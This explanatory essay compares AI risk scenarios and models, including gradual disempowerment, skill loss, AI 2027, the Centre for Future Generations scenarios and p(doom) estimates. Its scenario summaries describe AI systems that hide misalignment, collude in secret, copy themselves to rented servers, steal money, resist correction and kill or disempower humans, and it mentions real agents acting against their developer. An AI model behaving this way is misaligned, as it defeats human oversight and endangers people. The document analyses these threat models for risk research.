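Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This result is the most relevant to Kulveit's argument, because developers competing for approval might end up favouring answers that take over people's judgment. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

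None of this measures people's collective influence, but Sharma and colleagues suggest how it could be affected. Teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the teams' work reflects their members' values less well, more of the economy and culture would drift away from what people want. This remains a hypothesis. They also point out that losing a skill need not disempower anyone. Most people can't navigate by the stars, but they can get where they want to go with satellite navigation.

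### A threshold for lost skills

Losing skills matters more if people need them to check AI or to manage without it. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate how capable AI can become before human skill collapses. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill, D is the share of tasks people delegate and K is AI capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at rate α by practising the tasks they still do, and forget at rate β as they delegate. People with little skill learn slowly, and the small constant ε lets those with none begin to learn. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others are delegating (δ).

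When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep all their skill and delegate nothing, or lose all of it and delegate everything. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with random variation between them. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold for this loss of skill at about 0.85. Without the random variation, the skilled outcome remains stable until K reaches 1, so the threshold depends partly on how the simulation represents chance.

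Their evidence comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. With three shared parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But they fitted only the first equation, using each country's internet adoption as D. AI capability, K, appears only in the second equation, so the fit cannot test the threshold. It also provides little evidence about delegation to AI, because the data end in 2022.

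The fit is also less impressive than it looks. Three shared parameters can't reproduce the countries' very different starting scores, so the model must take those from the data. Much of the 94.6% may therefore reflect the fact that countries with high scores in 2003 mostly still had high scores later. Park and colleagues also compare models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. Their model scores 521, while two models that must estimate a starting level for each country score 541 and 547. If we count the 15 starting scores as parameters, their model's score rises to about 590, the worst of the three.

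At most, the test data support the claim that scores fell further where internet use was higher. Curriculum reforms, demographic change and the pandemic may also have contributed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish causality and describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

Their measure of K creates another problem. They divide AI's scores on four professional benchmarks by those of human experts and cap the result at 1. GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, so by this measure AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago. The cap also means that AI that far exceeds experts gets the same K as AI that equals them.

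The evidence that unused skills fade is stronger. Park and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others on an exam taken without it. Students whose AI gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. So how people use AI may matter as much as how capable it is. In the simulations at K = 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided nearly doubled their skill, but only from 0.16 to 0.31.

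### Whether people would respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, is the most detailed published reply to Kulveit. Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some of them will still own the capital. He argues that all income goes to people if AI systems own nothing, and that governments can tax AI systems that do earn money. He adds that people with money also decide which culture sells, even if AI produces most of it.

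Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition disempower them if they had truthful AI to warn them. He therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than everyone losing it. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

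Kulveit replied that property and taxes protect people only as long as the state enforces them, so people without wages would depend on the state even more. A pensioner who loses her pension may be unable to earn a living, while a worker who loses her savings still can. He also doubts that people with formal power would keep real control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them. An AI working for a ministry might likewise serve the institution rather than the minister.

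One critic objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and James II was overthrown. By that comparison, people would notice they were losing influence and fight back, which would make the process look more like an ordinary takeover.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a broader version of this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects political movements, backlash and conflict to change the course of events, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. There are already signs of this. Reuters reports that a backlash against the rapid AI build-out helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026.

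A simple model can include both kinds of feedback. Let x and z be the economic and political influence people have lost, in percentage points:

x′ = c + bz − ax

z′ = c + bx − az

Each year, automation takes c points of people's influence in each system. A loss in one system adds to the loss in the other at rate b, and people win back a fraction a of what they have lost, through laws, taxes or strikes. If the two losses start equal and a is larger than b, both settle at c/(a − b). With illustrative values of c = 1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, people lose 10 points in each system. If a is only 0.11, they eventually lose all 100, though the first half takes about 70 years. If b is at least as large as a, the losses grow until people have no influence left.

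Kulveit's argument holds only if b is large, or if a shrinks as people lose the means to respond. Davidson and Jedlička expect a to stay large. There are no good estimates of either number, and past technologies may not be much of a guide, because workers were still needed while they fought for new laws.

New human tasks would reduce c. Barr sees some evidence that AI is adding jobs, and people may keep paying for human judges, nurses or musicians. Park and colleagues tested a related idea by letting people spend the time they saved on a second skill. Total skill rose slightly when AI was good at only the first skill, but both skills collapsed when AI was good at both. The same reasoning suggests that new tasks protect people only if AI doesn't learn them just as quickly.

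Davidson also objects to treating delegation as a loss, because well-aligned AI might make better decisions than people do and give people more control over what happens to them. This seems right if people can take the decisions back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights has lost little if its engineers can switch back to the old system in an hour. If the engineers have retired and the old system no longer exists, the council's right to switch back is much harder to use.

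People may also fail to take decisions back from AI even when doing so is technically easy. A country that did this alone might fall behind its rivals, so its government might never use the power it still had. Agreements between countries could reduce that risk, as could a tax that removed AI's advantage where people wanted to keep human control.

### What to track instead of the chance of winning

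A contest model can completely miss this loss of influence, because there is no contest if people never object. People might be almost certain to win if they tried to switch AI off, but still lose influence every year because they don't try.

Gradual losses also lower people's chances in later contests. In the earlier series with m = 3, people had a 66% chance of winning when AI was 0.8 times as strong as they were. If delegating had already halved their effective strength, the ratio would be 1.6 and their chance would be 20%. Independence, θ, doesn't capture people's reliance on AI either, because it describes only how well AI could manage without people.

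Several other quantities would be more useful.

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Sources of public revenue | A government relies on a few AI companies and hardly needs taxes on wages |
| Ownership of capital | Fewer households could live on what they own |
| Human decisions that overrule AI | People almost never reject AI's advice, or nothing changes when they do |
| Unaided skill | Staff fail tasks they could once do without AI |
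| Cost and speed of withdrawal | A hospital or ministry can't operate for a week without AI |
| Speed of public response | Laws take longer to change than the systems they govern |

If officials rarely overrule an AI, they may have stopped checking its advice, or the AI may usually be right. An auditor could investigate by slipping known errors into the advice and counting how many the officials catch. It is easier to test whether an organisation can still work without its AI, because it can switch the AI off for a day and see what stops working. Regular trials would also give staff practice at working without it.

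## What published scenarios assume and how to compare them

A scenario is a connected account of how events might unfold. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome and need not explain how it would come about. A formal model calculates what follows from stated quantities, as the table of five contests did. A scenario can include things that are hard to put into equations, such as a leaked memo that turns voters against a company. Its writers also have to commit to an order of events, so readers can look for the step that seems least likely. Even an unlikely scenario can be useful, because a government can check whether its plans would survive it.

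The endings of published scenarios differ widely, but each usually depends on one or two assumptions.

### Whether people can correct a mistake in time

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains AI mainly to do AI research. In February 2027 China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and neither China nor the United States wants to slow down. A month later OpenBrain has AI that outperforms the best human programmers. By September its newest model, Agent-4, is better than people at AI research and has goals of its own. Staff find signs that it is working against them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it.

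In one ending of AI 2027, Agent-4's successor wins the government's trust, makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and kills nearly everyone in 2030, once robots can run the economy without people. In the other ending, the oversight committee returns to models whose reasoning people can read, and the company soon builds aligned superintelligence. People survive, but a very small group holds most of the power.

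The committee's vote matters to the ending only because people find the evidence while they can still shut Agent-4 down, and because they then solve alignment quickly. Eli Lifland, a co-author, doesn't expect alignment to be quick. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

*The future of AI*, published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes five scenarios with two endings each. In its Take-off scenario, AI also takes over AI research, but people hand it power more quietly. By 2030 the heads of organisations mostly approve what AI recommends, because its recommendations are nearly always right. The ending depends on whether the AI systems are aligned or only appear to be. In the bad ending, they negotiate in secret and build a joint successor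 that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. A few of the original systems care about people, so the successor leaves humans an area the size of North America, about 5% of the Earth's surface.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reduce such stories to four probabilities. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives by some date (p1), it then takes over (p2), and it is misaligned from the start (p3). If it is aligned at first, it may still go wrong later and resist correction (p4). The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

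p1 × p2 × (p3 + (1 − p3) × p4)

The result is about 18% with illustrative values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%. Growiec and Prettner use "takeover" for any case in which AI makes the main decisions and people can't interfere, even if people chose to hand over control. In their best outcome, an aligned AI is in charge and people become extremely rich.

The scenarios assume that a takeover is irreversible and that a single AI will end up dominating the rest. Both matter a great deal. For example, if people had an even chance of reversing a bad takeover in time, the 18% estimate would fall to 9%.

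Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much risk of immediate extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year after a takeover and 1.75% without one, and people discount future welfare by 1% a year. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, a risk of up to 69% is acceptable. If people are more averse to risk, so that welfare has an upper limit, the highest acceptable risk is about 7 in a million.

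The second figure also depends on how far people start above subsistence. The published results imply that initial consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If it were 47 times that level, the acceptable risk would be about 0.7%, a thousand times as high. So the acceptable risk depends at least as much on how one measures welfare as on anything about AI.

### How much work people hand over

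Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a much slower process. Inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and each takes time. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and more and more jobs to consist of directing and checking it.

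In this account, people keep control only if the limits on AI's access described earlier remain in place despite competition. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as a description, a prediction and a piece of advice, and new evidence can affect each differently. For example, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face counts against the prediction that companies will control their AI well, but strengthens the case for advising them to do so.

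Growiec (2026), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, rejects the comparison with ordinary technology. He argues that humans escaped the control of natural evolution because they could change the world far faster than it could respond, and that AI could outpace people in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because evolution couldn't anticipate humans or decide to restrict them.

Tobias Sytsma, whose model of rival blocs appeared earlier, has also compared an economy that keeps AI as a tool with one that lets it work independently. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, calculates output as

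Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L + ωN))^0.65

K is capital, A is technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people's work each agent does. In Tool World, N is zero, and AI only helps human researchers improve technology. In Agent World, AI agents also work and do research by themselves, and N grows with the stock of computing power. With nine agents for every worker, each as productive as a person, output would be about 4.5 times as high as without agents, for the same capital and technology.

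In 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 5.8% a year in Agent World and 2.0% in Tool World. On average, the Agent World economy ended up 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs account for much of that difference. Compounding the median growth rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, gives a ratio of about 1.7.

The results depend most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support, for which Sytsma uses a thousandfold range. He assumes that people have solved alignment, so the model can't show who would hold power. But it does suggest why people might give up power. Growth rises dramatically only when AI agents make up more than 90% of researchers, so people would have a strong incentive to remove the last human bottlenecks.

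In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI remains a tool because developers run short of good data and investors lose interest. In one ending, a final, enormous training run disappoints and society adapts comfortably. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research group removes that model's safeguards, and criminals then use it for automated cyberattacks.

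### How companies and governments respond

People and their institutions largely determine how CFG's other three scenarios end. In Big AI, five American companies come to dominate the market, and some of them threaten to leave Europe. The companies can put pressure on governments if Europeans have no good alternative, but otherwise they have to compete.

In Diplomacy, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000. Within weeks AI safety is at the top of the diplomatic agenda, and the United States and China later agree to restrict the release of more capable models. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI, which makes a licensing treaty possible. In the other, AI stops reasoning in language that people can read, safety research falls behind, and both governments begin to loosen the restrictions.

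The scenario relies on a small incident provoking a large response. As in the series of five contests, the outcome depends heavily on how strongly people respond to a warning. By December, the July 2026 break-in had not led to a comparable agreement between the United States and China.

The Arms race scenario describes a commitment problem between states. China fears that superhuman AI will give the United States a permanent military advantage, and neither country can verify what the other is doing. China proposes a pause, the United States refuses because it couldn't check compliance, and China then either invades Taiwan or blockades it. In the blockade version, the crisis ends in an uneasy truce with outside inspectors. No AI in the story is trying to gain power, and better verification might have prevented the crisis.

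### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Growth path | How capability becomes power | AI's aims | Unity of the sides | Human response | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Sudden | People grant access, then AI uses force | Its own | American and Chinese AI join forces | Too weak, because of rivalry | No |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Sudden after a short delay | People rely on AI they trust | Aligned after retraining | A small group controls the leading AI | Shutdown in time | From misalignment, but power stays concentrated |
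| AI as Normal Technology | Gradual | Slowly, within limits people set | Less important than good controls | Many firms and users | Ordinary regulation and engineering | Yes |
| Plateau | Levels off or jumps once | Mostly through human misuse | Set by users | Many developers | Adaptation and better defences | Yes |
| Big AI | Gradual | Through market dominance | Set by companies | Companies against governments | Regulation of uneven strength | Only with other suppliers |
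| Diplomacy | Accelerating | Through weak security | Completes tasks by forbidden means | States cooperate, with mistrust | Strong after a warning | Yes, at first |
| Arms race | Accelerating | Through military use | Set by states | Two rival states | Secrecy, threats or war | Doubtful after a nuclear war |
| Take-off | Accelerating | Leaders follow AI's advice | Aligned, or only apparently so | Many AIs that may merge | Too slow | No, in the bad ending |
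| Tool World | About 2% a year | Not modelled | Serves people | One economy | AI stays a tool | Not modelled |
| Agent World | About 6% a year on average | Not modelled | Aligned by assumption | One economy | None | Not modelled |
| Growiec and Prettner | 20–30% a year after a takeover | With probability p2 | Misaligned with probability p3 | One dominant AI | Only before a takeover | No |

The scenarios in the grid often differ in several columns at once. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* differ in every column, so evidence about the speed of AI research can't settle which is closer to the truth. Growth could be sudden while organisations still restricted AI's access, or gradual while people carelessly handed over control, as in gradual disempowerment. The grid has no row for either combination.

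### *AI 2027* and the events of 2026

Much of *AI 2027* is set in the future, but some of its dated predictions can be compared with events.

| Date in the story | Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster at the leading company | OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March and 46% in October |
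| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Anthropic's chief executive puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Late 2026 | The job market for junior programmers is in turmoil | Little displacement overall, with signs of it among younger, less experienced workers |
| Late 2026 | 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | A backlash against the AI build-out helped decide the midterm elections |

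The first prediction was probably a little early, because by the rough calculation given earlier, the agents' share of tasks in March was too small to make research 50% faster. The political response was arguably stronger than in the story. The prediction that China would concentrate its AI research in a state-led project in mid-2026 looks weaker, since Rendall and colleagues saw little public sign that China was racing to superintelligence.

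AI misbehaviour came earlier than in the story, where staff don't discover an AI working against its developer until autumn 2027. The agents in the July 2026 break-in were already acting against OpenAI's wishes, though they seem to have lacked lasting goals like Agent-4's.

We can infer little about the ending from these results. CFG's Big AI and Take-off scenarios also have AI speeding up progress by about 50% in 2026, but Big AI leads to corporate dominance and Take-off possibly to the end of human control. The Plateau scenario is easier to judge, because it has progress slowing further in late 2026, but OpenAI's agents were then doing twice as well as in March.

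In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, which is a sharper test. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the complex coding tasks mentioned earlier, so real AI would have to improve very quickly to match the scenario.

The AI 2027 authors have revised their forecasts in both directions. According to *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP interview, the timeline resembled Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, but by mid-2025 none of the authors had 2027 as a median. A critic then found errors in the model behind the forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says the main correction would have delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months.

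In 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, moved its forecast earlier and reported that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time before it could automate coding, and he cut this to one-year tasks. If the length of task AI can manage doubles every six months, that change alone makes the date more than nine months earlier, which would cancel the previous correction.

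Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen have since proposed a way to avoid the kind of race they described. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan they wrote with four others to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries.

### What a six-week delay changes

The AI Futures Project also uses its model of AI progress to evaluate policies. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers' choices can change how dangerous AI is. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

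The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose the new model would make research faster by a fraction g. Delaying it by D days then sets research back by

D × g / (1 + g)

If the new model would make research 6% faster, a 42-day delay sets research back about 2.4 days. If it would make research 50% faster, the delay sets research back 14 days. Stopping all research for six weeks would set it back the full 42 days. Lifland's model is far more detailed, but this calculation shows why his result depends on how much the next model would speed up research and on what researchers do in the meantime.

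Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if companies applied the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that the 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively.

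Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their similar results are not independent confirmation.

The estimate of two to three days could be too high or too low. If a competitor reached the dangerous capabilities first, a delay at Anthropic alone might not postpone them. But one reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow the company further.

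The estimate also doesn't measure all the intended benefits of the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft like the one in *AI 2027*, even if the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only days.

### Working rules

Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one affects the result. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, with the illustrative values used earlier, halving one probability has quite a different effect from halving another.

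| Change | Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Halve the chance that such AI arrives (p1) | 8.8% |
| Halve the chance that it takes over (p2) | 8.8% |
| Halve the chance that it is misaligned from the start (p3) | 12.8% |
| Halve the chance that it later resists correction (p4) | 14.8% |

Halving p3 removes less than half of the risk because AI that is aligned at first may still go wrong later. Pairs of endings in published scenarios are harder to compare because they rarely differ in only one assumption. In CFG's Big AI, for example, the two endings differ in both what American law requires and how good Europe's own AI is.

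The probability of each step should be conditional on the steps before it. A 30% chance of misalignment given a takeover is different from a 30% chance of a misaligned takeover. If p1 is 80% and p2 is 50%, the first claim implies a 12% chance of a misaligned takeover. Policy estimates should also state their conditions. Lifland's estimate of two to three days, for example, applies only if research continues.

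Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as told, so it helps to leave out details that the argument doesn't need. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has an 11% chance of happening exactly as told. Lifland acknowledges this trade-off in the AXRP interview but thinks specific stories are still worth working through. Detail also makes a story feel more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Forecasters who were asked about a break following a Soviet invasion of Poland rated it more likely than those who were given no explanation for the break.

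A model of a growing capability gap should include how people respond and how long they take. In *AI 2027*, the most important response is a single vote in autumn 2027, but voters and at least one AI company had already begun to respond in 2026. Responses can also make matters worse, as when one country's secret project prompts another country to start its own. Even a formal model can leave out responses, as EleutherAI's leaves out changes in policy.

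The last step in comparing scenarios is to name in advance what would count against each one. If AI does most research tasks by the end of 2027 but research is hardly any faster, the feedback loop is weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. If hospitals and banks let AI act without human approval as soon as it is able to, *AI as Normal Technology* is wrong about how slowly organisations hand over control. Growiec and Prettner's assumption that an AI takeover is irreversible is the hardest to test, because the evidence against it would be people taking back control after one. A weaker test, available sooner, is whether a government that has let AI run an important service can take it back when it tries.
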